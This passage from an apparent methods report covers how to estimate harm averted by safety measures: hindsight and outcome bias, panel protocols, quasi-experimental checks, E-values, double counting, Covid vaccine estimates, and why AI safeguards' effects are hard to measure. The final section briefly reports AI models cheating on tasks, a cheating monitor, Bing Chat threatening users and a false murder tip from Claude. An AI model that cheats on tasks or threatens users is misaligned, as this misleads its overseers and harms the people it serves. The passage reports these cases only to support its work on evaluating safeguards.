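In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending without knowing what had happened. Four other groups each read that a different ending was the true one. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

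Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, students had to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average gain was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when students guessed the answers of others who did not know the outcome. Neither figure was significantly lower than 10.8.

The ending students read also changed which facts they thought were relevant. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats. A panel on the voice-cloning tool might similarly remember the one sceptical memo and forget the alarming ones.

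Fischhoff and Beyth's study of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union provides the result closest to the case where no harm follows a warning. People estimated the chances of various events before the trips and tried to recall their estimates up to six months later. For events they believed had not happened, they remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had.

In the 1975 experiment, telling students how an event ended roughly doubled the odds they gave that ending, on average. If learning of a quiet ending has the same effect, an estimated 30% chance of a wave of fraud falls to about 18%, because the odds against it double from 7:3 to 14:3. The real shift may be smaller, because the students' estimates moved most for unlikely endings, and a quiet ending is often the likelier one. The students also judged what had happened, not what would have happened without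 a precaution, so the experiment does not directly measure the error in an estimate of Y(0).

Later research suggests a moderate effect. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found that knowing the outcome moved answers by an average of 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39). With an effect of that size, about 65% of people who know the outcome would give a higher estimate than the average person who does not. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had found a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. They called the effect small and estimated that it might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the task.

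Replications of the 1975 study have had mixed results. According to FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, Chen and colleagues found a d of 0.60 among 890 people in 2021. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a d of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but that study also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so it may not be independent. Because the results vary this much, an analyst can't correct a panel's answers by adding back a standard amount.

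### What a quiet ending should change

Experts can sensibly revise their estimates of a danger after the event, because the outcome is evidence about that danger. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who learned the answers to some questions remembered their guesses as closer to the truth than they were. They also made better guesses on new questions, so the bias occurred alongside real learning.

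How far to revise depends on the response. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or baseless. If it is sound, the harm has an 80% chance of arriving without a response and a 20% chance with one. If it is baseless, the harm never arrives. When people respond and nothing happens, the probability that the warning was sound should fall only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

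If nobody had responded and nothing had happened, the 0.8 would be 0.2 and the answer would be 17%. An expert who forgets about the response will use 0.2 when 0.8 is correct. The more effective people believe the response was, the less the absence of harm should change their view of the warning.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the probabilities that the decision-maker had known, so that the result carried no information about the quality of the decision. In one case, a heart operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). A physician's choice to operate scored 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across seven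 pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). The effect was smaller when the patient made the decision (d = 0.77). Only 44 participants said outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (d = 0.64).

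The bias can work in either direction when people judge a precaution. Baron and Hershey also studied gambles for money, and people rated a choice more highly when the option not chosen turned out badly. With a precaution, the option not chosen is to do nothing, and nobody sees how that would have turned out. People who assume that all would have been well will call the precaution wasteful, while those who assume that disaster was certain may praise a precaution that cost far too much. When no disaster occurs, hindsight bias encourages the first assumption.

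Suppose the delay cost the company $1 million in sales and removed a 30% chance of $10 million in fraud. On these figures it was a good decision, because it averted $3 million in expected harm. But even without the delay, there was a 70% chance of no wave of fraud. Someone who judges each such precaution by whether the harm would have happened without it will wrongly condemn most of them.

Baron and Hershey accept that results can be fair evidence of how good a decision was when little else is known. A bad accident is some evidence that managers ignored something, especially if they have reason to hide what they knew. There is less reason to consider the result when the decision is better documented.

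### Doctors, auditors and other professionals

Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) report that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts, while Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias. Researchers have documented the bias in medical diagnosis and auditing. In a study of investment bankers, those with more hindsight bias earned less.

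In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, clinicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal or brain injury, and then learned which was correct. Clinicians who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than those who did not, but they still showed some.

Political experts also misremember their forecasts. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Philip Tetlock's research, reports that many claimed to have given higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had. They also resisted changing their minds. After a surprising result, experts who relied on one big idea revised their beliefs by only 19% as much as their own earlier answers implied they should, while those who drew on many ideas revised theirs by 59% as much.

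### Failed forecasts that almost came true

An expert who predicted a disaster that never came can say that it nearly happened. In Tetlock (1998), *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, experts accepted claims that history had almost gone differently when those claims protected their failed forecasts. This "I was almost right" defence was most common among experts who liked simple, definite explanations. It leads people to give too much credit to the warning, and also to the response if the expert says that the response prevented the disaster.

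Sceptics have a matching defence. Tetlock found that experts rejected claims of close calls that threatened their account of the past, and called this the "I was not almost wrong" defence. When no disaster follows a warning, someone who always thought the danger was exaggerated may dismiss good evidence that luck played a part. A panel can test for both defences by asking each member what they would accept as a close call in a case where a close call would favour the other side.

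Some close calls are real. The power failure at the Catawba nuclear plant carried an estimated 2 in 1,000 chance of core damage, and the engineers could list the further failures needed for an accident. An expert who says that a wave of fraud almost happened should also say what else would have had to happen and how likely that was.

Experts can also overestimate the probability of alternative outcomes when they have no forecast to defend. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) reports studies in which professional observers of world politics judged alternative histories more probable after imagining them in detail. In one case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, experts who considered several specific ways it could have ended in war tended to give war a higher total probability than those who considered war as a single possibility.

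Suppose a panel puts the chance of a wave of fraud at 20%. If the same panel were asked separately about waves of calls from fake relatives, fake bank staff and fake managers, it might say 12%, 10% and 8%, for a total of 30%. The estimate of harm averted would then rise by half, although the danger is the same. Asking the panel for the probability of no wave at all, and making all the answers add up to 100%, would reveal the inconsistency but not whether 20% or 30% is closer to the truth.

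### Escaping by luck

Near misses can mislead the people who experience them. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options, apparently because those near misses made the danger feel smaller.

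The way an event is described also affects how people judge it. In later work with Matthew Cronin on hurricanes, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who heard only that a house had escaped damage became less willing to protect themselves. Emphasizing how close the damage had come removed or reversed this effect. For instance, a panel could hear that a spam filter stopped Claude's false murder tip, or that only a spam filter kept the tip from reaching a detective. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes the system sound resilient and the second makes it sound fragile. Panels should therefore see both, along with any figures on how often the filter fails.

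### Which remedies work

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier view might reduce it.

Writing a forecast down before the outcome is known is the best protection against misremembering it. The forecast should give the chance of harm both with and without the response. A forecast of "30% chance of a wave of fraud" can't be used to estimate the harm averted if nobody knows whether the forecaster assumed a response. People can still explain away a wrong forecast, but a written record makes it harder to deny that it was wrong.

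Keeping assessors unaware of the outcome prevents both biases, but having them pretend not to know it is a poor substitute, as Fischhoff's students show. No panel can be unaware that an AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so keeping assessors unaware is more practical for narrow questions. For example, people who had not followed the Grok affair could estimate how many images users would make without restrictions, using only data from before 8 January 2026.

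Comparing informed and uninformed assessors would also measure the bias directly, but detecting an effect of 0.39 takes about 100 people in each group. An ordinary panel of ten or twenty is too small, so it is better to have uninformed members make the estimate.

The evidence is more mixed on considering the opposite, which means explaining how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective, citing studies in finance, accounting and law as well as the clinician study. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller on average in studies that tried to reduce it. Their abstract groups different techniques together, so one could be effective even if the others are weak.

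The technique can also backfire, because people asked for ten alternatives find it difficult to think of them and may conclude that the alternatives were implausible. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three. A short list also limits the inflation in perceived likelihood that Tetlock and Lebow found, although even two vivid stories can seem more likely than they should.

Judging the process means asking whether a decision was sensible given the information, costs and options at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. Their 44 participants show that agreeing that results should not count is not enough to prevent the bias. Judging the process also requires good records, because a company that writes its own account of a decision afterwards can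 make almost any process look careful.

### A protocol for a retrospective panel

No experiment has tested the following steps as a package, but each addresses one of the errors above.

1. Someone outside the panel collects the forecasts and evidence that existed on the day of the decision, including evidence against the warning, and leaves out everything later.
2. The organiser recruits people who do not know the outcome where possible, and records what the others already know.
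3. Working alone from this file, each member estimates the harm with and without the response, and rates the decision.
4. Each member writes down two ways in which the harm could have arrived and two reasons why it might not have arrived even without the response, then revises the estimates if necessary. The probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to 100%.
5. The organiser reveals the outcome and any near misses, described both as escapes and as close calls.
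6. Members estimate the harm again. Anyone who changes an answer names the new evidence that justifies it, and anyone who claims a close call states what else had to go wrong and how likely that was.
7. The organiser publishes both sets of answers.

Analysts should judge the decision by the estimates made before the outcome, because these use only what people could have known at the time. They should calculate the harm averted from the later estimates, which can include what the outcome revealed about the danger. If the two sets differ greatly and the members can't point to new evidence, hindsight is the likely cause, and the earlier estimates deserve more weight.

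## Checking an estimate and turning it into a total

Researchers can partly check the methods that use data by applying them to a programme that someone has also tested in a randomised trial.

The usual check is called a within-study comparison. Researchers keep the people who received the programme in the trial, set aside the randomised control group, and estimate the effect again with a comparison that nobody randomised. Then

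bias = (non-randomised estimate − trial estimate) / standard deviation of the outcome.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts test scores, wages and hospital visits on one scale. Researchers often accept a bias within 0.10 standard deviations, which in education is the difference between the 50th and the 54th percentile. For safety measures, a bias of that size can be large compared with the effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 workplaces, the standard deviation is 3.2 injuries a year, so the accepted bias is up to 0.32 injuries per workplace, and the inspections averted 0.36. A method could therefore meet this standard and still miss almost the whole effect, or estimate it at nearly twice its true size.

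### How often the methods match a trial

Chaplin, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design*, combined 15 within-study comparisons of regression discontinuity with trials and found an average bias below 0.01 standard deviations. After they pulled each study's noisy result towards the average, every estimate was within 0.07 standard deviations of its trial result. The unadjusted estimates varied much more, especially in small samples, so a single regression discontinuity estimate is less reliable than the average suggests.

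Time series with a comparison group have a similar record. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* covers 12 studies, ten with a trial as the benchmark and two with a regression discontinuity. The average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations, and all but one of the individual results fell within 0.10 of the benchmark.

How closely other comparison-group designs match a trial depends on what the analyst knows about the groups. Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, combined 39 within-study comparisons. They sorted the designs by whether the analyst had an earlier measurement of the outcome, a comparison group from the same local area, and data on at least four kinds of background characteristics. The table gives the estimated chance that a new result from each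 design would fall within 0.10 standard deviations of the trial result.

| What the analyst has | Cautious analysis | Less cautious analysis |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 26% | 10% |
| Background data only | 37% | 42% |
| Local comparison group only | 38% | 46% |
| Earlier outcome only | 55% | 63% |
| Local group and background data | 47% | 21% |
| Earlier outcome and background data | 61% | 99% |
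| Earlier outcome and local group | 64% | 96% |
| All three | 69% | 99% |

The cautious analysis allows for more ways in which a future study could differ from past ones. Each row rests on only a few studies, and the studies vary from row to row, so small differences between rows mean little. But an earlier measurement of the outcome is clearly the most useful single item in both columns. This supports methods such as difference-in-differences and synthetic control, which depend on a record of harm from before the response.

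A time series without a comparison group is riskier. Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015) dropped the control groups from eight trials of changes in health care and fitted a segmented regression to the remaining data (*A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*). In eight of nine comparisons, the regression's 95% confidence interval overlapped with the trial's.

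The exception was a trial that sent doctors brief educational messages about diabetes. The share of patients' blood tests that met a target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. An analyst with data only from these doctors' patients would have credited the messages. But the same change occurred among patients of doctors who received no messages, and Fretheim and colleagues could not find out why.

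Checking whether intervals overlap is also a loose test of whether two estimates agree. In a trial of chest pain units in British hospitals, the usual trial analysis estimated that the units raised admissions by 1.5 percentage points (−2.7 to 5.8), while the time series analysis estimated a fall of 5.2 points (1.3 to 9.0). These intervals overlap even though the estimates have opposite signs. The trial analysis may be the weaker of the two because it ignored a rise in admissions before the units opened. Subtracting the control hospitals' series from the treated hospitals' series gave a larger fall of 8.1 points.

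Baicker and Svoronos (2019) found a worse failure using data from Oregon. In 2008 the state held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Baicker and Svoronos showed that a time series of the winners alone would have given large, statistically significant effects with the wrong sign.

Regression to the mean can produce this error. Suppose applicants normally make 20 hospital visits a month per 100 people, but 30 in the month they apply, because illness prompts people to seek insurance. The winners then average 22 visits, so comparing their visits before and after suggests that insurance cut visits by 8. But the losers go back to 20, so insurance actually raised visits by 2.

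The Oregon lottery also casts doubt on some studies that did have comparison groups. Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker, in *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime*, found no significant effect of Medicaid on criminal charges or convictions, and their confidence intervals rule out most of the reductions estimated in non-randomised studies. Some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference in effects, since insuring a whole community could affect crime differently from insuring scattered lottery winners.

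These comparisons cover only programmes that somebody could randomise. Of the 39 studies that Zurovac and colleagues used, 24 concerned academic achievement and only two concerned health. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) reports that the wider literature shows both close matches and large discrepancies, and offers no general way to learn how biased a new set of studies is. An analyst of a safety law can therefore use this evidence to choose a study design, but not to correct the result for bias.

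### One tobacco law, seven estimates

When no trial exists, an analyst can at least apply several methods to the same data. Mendez did this for Proposition 99, California's 1988 tobacco law, in *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*. One of the six methods comes in two versions, so there are seven estimates.

| Method | What stands in for California without the law | Fall in packs per head per year |
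|---|---|---|
| Before and after | California in 1984–1988 | 27.0 |
| Difference-in-differences | Nevada's change over the same years | 5.7 |
| Time series, straight line | California's trend from 1970 to 1988 | 28.3 |
| Time series, ARIMA | A forecast from California's record | −4.5 (a rise) |
| Segmented regression | The same straight trend, at the start of 1989 | 20.1 |
| Synthetic control | A weighted average of five states | 18.9 |
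| Bayesian time series | A forecast that also uses other states | 12.8 |

Only the ARIMA forecast suggests that the law increased smoking. Software chose the version of the model that best balanced fit and simplicity over 19 years of data. That version tracks changes in the slope of the series. Sales had been falling faster and faster in the late 1980s, and the model projected this trend forward 12 years, giving an average of about 56 packs per head. Californians actually bought 60. The 95% range for the effect runs from a fall of 29 packs to a rise of 38, so this estimate is too uncertain to be useful or to contradict the others.

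Comparing California with Nevada gives a low estimate of 5.7 packs per person, because sales fell in Nevada too, by 21.3 packs compared with California's 27.0. But Nevadans had been buying 143 packs each and Californians only 99. If California's sales without the law would have fallen by the same percentage as Nevada's, rather than by the same number of packs, California would have averaged 84 packs. It averaged 72, so the estimate rises to about 12.

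Mendez reports that five of six methods agree on a fall of 13 to 20 packs, but only three of the seven estimates in the table are in that range. One of those three, the 20.1 from the segmented regression, is there by coincidence. It is only the immediate drop in 1989, and the same regression shows the gap growing by 1.5 packs a year. Averaged over 1989 to 2000, the regression's estimate is 28.3, the same as the straight-line estimate, because both extend the same line.

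Counting how many methods agree is a poor test because methods can share the same error. The before-and-after comparison and the straight line both use data from California alone, so their estimates of the law's effect include any faster decline in smoking that happened nationwide. Synthetic control and the Bayesian time series use other states to remove that decline, which makes 13 to 19 packs the better-supported range. The Bayesian estimate is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32 packs to a rise of 6. The estimated fall also increases to 21 packs if the model leaves out income, prices and other background data.

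### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a result. Rambachan and Roth's method does this for the parallel trends assumption. For a comparison of two groups, many analysts use the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017.

Suppose 1% of customers who turn on a bank's fraud warnings lose money to fraud in a year, compared with 2% of other customers. The risk ratio is 0.5. For a ratio below 1, let R be its inverse, which here is 2. Then

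E-value = R + √[R(R − 1)] = 2 + √2 = 3.41.

The obvious confounder is carelessness, since careless customers may be less likely to turn on the warnings and more likely to fall for a fraud. Carelessness could explain the whole result if it were 3.41 times as common among customers without the warnings and made fraud 3.41 times as likely. If either number were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For example, if carelessness made fraud only 2.5 times as likely, it would have to be 6 times as common among customers without the warnings.

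Even a confounder of that strength usually explains only part of the difference. Links of 3.41 could account for the halved risk on their own only if every customer without the warnings were careless, along with 29% of those who have them. If the shares were 34% and 10%, carelessness would make fraud 1.47 times as common in the group without warnings, and the warnings would have to account for the rest of the difference.

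Small effects are much easier to explain away. A measure that seems to cut harm by 10% has an E-value of only 1.46, and many safety laws have effects of about that size. The analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If the interval for the fraud warnings runs up to a risk ratio of 0.8, that E-value is 1.81.

An E-value means little without something to compare it with. If age and income each multiply the risk of fraud by 1.5, a hidden factor with links of 3.41 would have to be far more important than anything the bank has measured. However, the threshold applies to all hidden confounders combined, so several modest ones might reach it together. The E-value also covers only confounding, so it would not show whether customers who received warnings report fraud less often, or whether criminals have moved on to other people.

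### From an effect to a total

A study usually gives an effect per person, workplace or region. To get a total,

harm averted = effect per unit × number of units − displaced harm − extra harm from riskier behaviour.

Suppose a trial finds that a new warning in a payment app averts 2 frauds a year per 10,000 users. The company has 5 million users, but only 3 million install the update, so the warning averts 600 frauds a year among them, not the 1,000 calculated from all 5 million. If criminals redirect a quarter of the blocked attempts to customers of other apps and succeed there, 150 of those frauds still happen.

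People who feel protected may also take more risks. Users who trust the warning might become less careful with payments outside the app, leading to 50 extra frauds. The total is then 600 − 150 − 50 = 400. An analyst should subtract only the harm that the study did not already count. If users became careless inside the app, the trial's estimate of 2 frauds per 10,000 already accounts for the resulting frauds.

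The total also depends on the study's effect applying to everyone who received the response. If the study enrolled only people at high risk, as Twitter's trial did, multiplying its effect by the number of all a company's customers can overstate the total many times over.

If the effect is between 1 and 3 frauds per 10,000 and the displaced share is between 10% and 50%, the total could be as low as 100 or as high as 760. As with expert estimates, both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, so a range of roughly 150 to 650 is more reasonable.

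### When several measures claim the same life

Suppose there would be 100 frauds without any protection. A filter alone would stop 60 of them, and a bank's identity check alone would stop 50. If each stops the same share of whatever reaches it, 40 frauds get past the filter and 20 of those get past the check, so together they avert 80. But the filter's maker can claim 60 and the bank can claim 50, for a total of 110, which is more than the number of frauds there would have been without protection. Each claim correctly counts the frauds that one measure would stop if the other didn't exist.

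The right figure depends on the decision. If the choice is whether to scrap the filter and keep the identity check, the filter averts 30 frauds, because frauds would rise from 20 to 50 without it. To divide the credit between the two measures, an analyst can use the Shapley value, which averages each measure's contribution over every possible order of introduction. The filter averts 60 frauds if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 45. The check averts 50 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, for an average of 35. The averages add up to 80, the number of frauds the two measures avert together.

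When measures depend on each other, the harm they avert can be counted twice. If a screening test and a treatment save 100 lives together and none separately, removing either one would mean 100 more deaths. Each could then be credited with saving 100 lives, giving a total of 200 when only 100 were saved.

Large published totals can overlap in the same way. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccines against 14 diseases averted 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, of which measles vaccines averted 93.7 million. *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* estimates 97 million lives saved between 2000 and 2030, with a range of 80 to 120 million. Adding the two would count many children twice. Estimates for programmes that improve nutrition or medical care could also include some of the children who would otherwise have died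 of measles.

### Deaths averted by Covid-19 vaccines

Estimates of the deaths averted by Covid-19 vaccines differ far more than their stated ranges suggest. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. Using officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths in the year from 8 December 2020, with a range of 13.7 to 15.9 million. Using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, they estimated 19.8 million. This is well outside the first range, which leaves out uncertainty about which death count to use.

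Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 2.5 million deaths were averted through 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. They attributed 57% of these to the Omicron period, which began just as Watson and colleagues' year ended. That leaves about 1.1 million for the earlier period. Watson and colleagues' estimates are therefore 13 to 18 times as large over roughly the same months, compared with 6 to 8 times for the headline figures.

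Reduced transmission explains little of the gap. Watson and colleagues included people whom vaccines protected indirectly by slowing the spread of the virus, while Ioannidis and colleagues counted only vaccinated people. But direct protection accounts for 15.5 million of the 19.8 million. For vaccinated people,

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of those who would have died × reduction in the risk of death.

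The table shows how moderate disagreements multiply. It uses invented inputs, not those of either team, for 700 million vaccinated people over 60.

| | Lower inputs | Higher inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Would have caught the virus that year | 10% | 40% |
| Would have died if infected | 2% | 4% |
| Reduction in the risk of death | 75% | 90% |
| Deaths averted | 1.1 million | 10.1 million |

The weakest part of the higher estimate is the number of infections expected without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people's contacts would still have changed over 2021 as they did. But in many countries people met more often that year partly because they had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, rising deaths would probably have kept more of them at home. Estimates for lockdowns have the same problem. If so, vaccines averted fewer deaths than estimated, but they also spared people another year of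 restrictions.

The two teams also differ on how deadly the virus was. In 2021 Ioannidis put the average risk of death at about 0.15% per infection worldwide. At that rate, infecting everyone on Earth once would have killed about 12 million people, fewer than the 14.4 million whom vaccines supposedly saved in one year. But the World Health Organization estimates 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. At 0.15%, that many deaths would have required almost 10 billion infections, more than the world's population. Some excess deaths had other causes, such as overloaded hospitals, but the average risk was probably well above 0.15%. The 2025 estimate uses a separate rate for each age group, and if those rates are also too low, so is the estimate.

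Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that vaccines cut the risk of death by 75% before Omicron and 50% afterwards. Many studies from 2021 found a reduction of about 90% for recently vaccinated people, but they may overstate the benefit because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. By the E-value formula, a true 75% would look like 90% only if good health were associated with both vaccination and survival by risk ratios of at least 4.4. In any case, moving from 75% to 90% raises the total by only a fifth, so most of the gap must come from the numbers of infections and the risk of death.

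Both teams' figures imply that vaccines averted more than a million deaths by the end of 2021. A summary should give both estimates and explain what each assumes, because an average would hide the disagreement. It should also give the years of life gained. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated 14.8 million, or about 6 years per death averted, since most of the people saved were old. For the 50 years of vaccination against other diseases, mostly in young children, the average was 58 years per death averted.

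### A checklist for reporting a total

1. Name the response, the places and dates it covers, and the alternative that defines the counterfactual.
2. Give the effect per unit with its confidence interval, and the record of that method against trials in the most similar field.
3. Report the result of at least one method that relies on a different assumption, even if it disagrees.
4. State how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to erase the effect, and compare it with the strongest one in the data.
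5. Give the number of people or places that actually received the response, and say how they differ from those in the study.
6. Subtract displaced harm and harm from riskier behaviour. If nobody has measured them, say so and say how large they would have to be to cancel the benefit.
7. List other measures that could claim the same harm, and don't add their totals to this one.
8. Say how much of the harm the response prevented and how much it only postponed.
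9. Give a range that covers the main assumptions as well as sampling error, and name the assumption that changes the total most.

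## Why the effects of AI safeguards are hard to identify

Seat belt laws suit the methods described so far because cars changed slowly, American states passed their laws in different years, and each law had a definite start date. Drivers could not avoid the law by switching to another brand of car, and police recorded almost every death. AI safeguards usually lack several of these advantages. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that governments set up in 2023, it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and their effectiveness varies over time and between uses.

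### Models change within months

Most methods that don't use random assignment need data on harm from before the response, collected under conditions similar to those after it. AI products rarely stay the same long enough to provide this. Google announced a new model on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Seven weeks later, Willison (2026), who blogs about AI models, listed the Gemini 4 line-up as Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen.

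An interrupted time series needs about two years of monthly data before the response and one year after. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, task length grows about 90-fold over the three years, so a trend fitted to the first two years mostly describes models much weaker than those in use after the response.

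Models' behaviour also changes from one version to the next, with or without a new safeguard. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Suppose a company's last two models cheated on 8% and 4% of tasks. The company adds a cheating monitor to its next model, and the rate falls to 2%. The monitor had no effect on the rate if it would have halved again anyway, but two earlier models are too few to show whether it would have.

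Even a good trial can go out of date because people find new uses for a product. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-week experiment that tests a coding agent on routine debugging, after which customers start using the agent to migrate code. If only the mix of tasks changes, an analyst can reweight the results. But data on debugging can't show how a safeguard performs on a task that nobody attempted during the trial.

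### Few users go untreated

Comparing users of the same model in the same week avoids most of these problems, but it requires some users to lack the safeguard, and companies usually release a model and its safeguards to everyone at once.

Rival companies are a poor comparison group if they adopt similar measures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents a month. One adds a filter that averts 40 of them, and the other copies the filter and averts 35. A difference-in-differences estimate of the first filter's effect would be only 5 incidents averted a month.

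Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are another possible comparison. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes why they might cause more harm. But people who expect a protected model to refuse them may choose an open one instead, so a higher rate of misuse would partly reflect who uses open models.

A developer can compare a model with and without a safeguard while keeping every user protected. Chou and colleagues describe shadow evaluations, in which a company runs two models on the same live requests but shows users only one of the answers. A developer could show users the protected model's answer and only record the unprotected model's. If the unprotected model gave dangerous instructions in response to 600 of 10,000 risky requests and the protected model did so for 50, the safeguard prevented 550 dangerous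 answers. The developer still would not know what users would have done with those answers, or how many got the same information elsewhere.

### Safeguards arrive with new capabilities

Developers tend to add safeguards when a model becomes more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists training measures, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, account enforcement and a trusted access programme. If all of these start on the day a model comes out, nobody can separate their effects from each other or from the effect of the new model.

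Introducing a safeguard at the same time as a new model can make a useful safeguard look harmful. Suppose an old model leads to 2 incidents per million users. Its replacement leads to 4 with safeguards, but would lead to 10 without them. A before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the safeguards added 2 incidents per million users, when they averted 6.

A company could avoid this by adding the new safeguard to the old model a month before the new model comes out. Users would get protection earlier, and the safeguard would have its own start date. The result would apply to the old model, though, and the safeguard might work less well on a more capable one.

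Laws also lack a clear start date. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that guidance may supply details after a law passes, agency funding may come even later, and courts can change what the same text requires. An analyst can exclude the transition period, but a one-year transition may span several generations of AI models.

### Users can switch to another model

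A safeguard on one model averts little harm if people can use another to do the same thing. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months on average. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them.

Suppose a safeguard blocks 80 harmful uses a month. For the first four months, no other model can do what the blocked users want, so the safeguard averts all 80 each month. Then an open-weight model becomes capable enough and three quarters of the blocked users switch to it, so the safeguard averts 20 a month. Over a year it averts 4 × 80 + 8 × 20 = 480 harmful uses, but the company records 960 blocked uses.

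There is little evidence on how many people switch. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that American limits on access to the most advanced models were increasing business interest in open-source alternatives. That suggests customers respond quickly to restrictions, but criminals may respond differently from law-abiding companies. The study of deepfake sites after the TAKE IT DOWN Act also lacked a total across all sites.

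One solution is to count harm regardless of which tool was used, such as all the fraud losses at a bank. This includes displaced harm but makes the effect harder to see. If criminals use a particular model for 5% of frauds and a safeguard prevents half of those, total fraud falls by 2.5%, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

### Companies hold the logs

Developers know what safety problems they have found and how people use their products, but they disclose only some of this. Bengio and colleagues say that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. Outsiders often rely on press reports, which *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats as an early warning rather than a full measure of harm.

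Companies also have reasons not to document problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later be used against the company in court. The paper also describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them.

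*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* classes usage logs as evidence of correlation only. Even if the logs were complete, they might show that users with a safeguard make fewer dangerous requests, but they would not by themselves show whether the safeguard is the reason.

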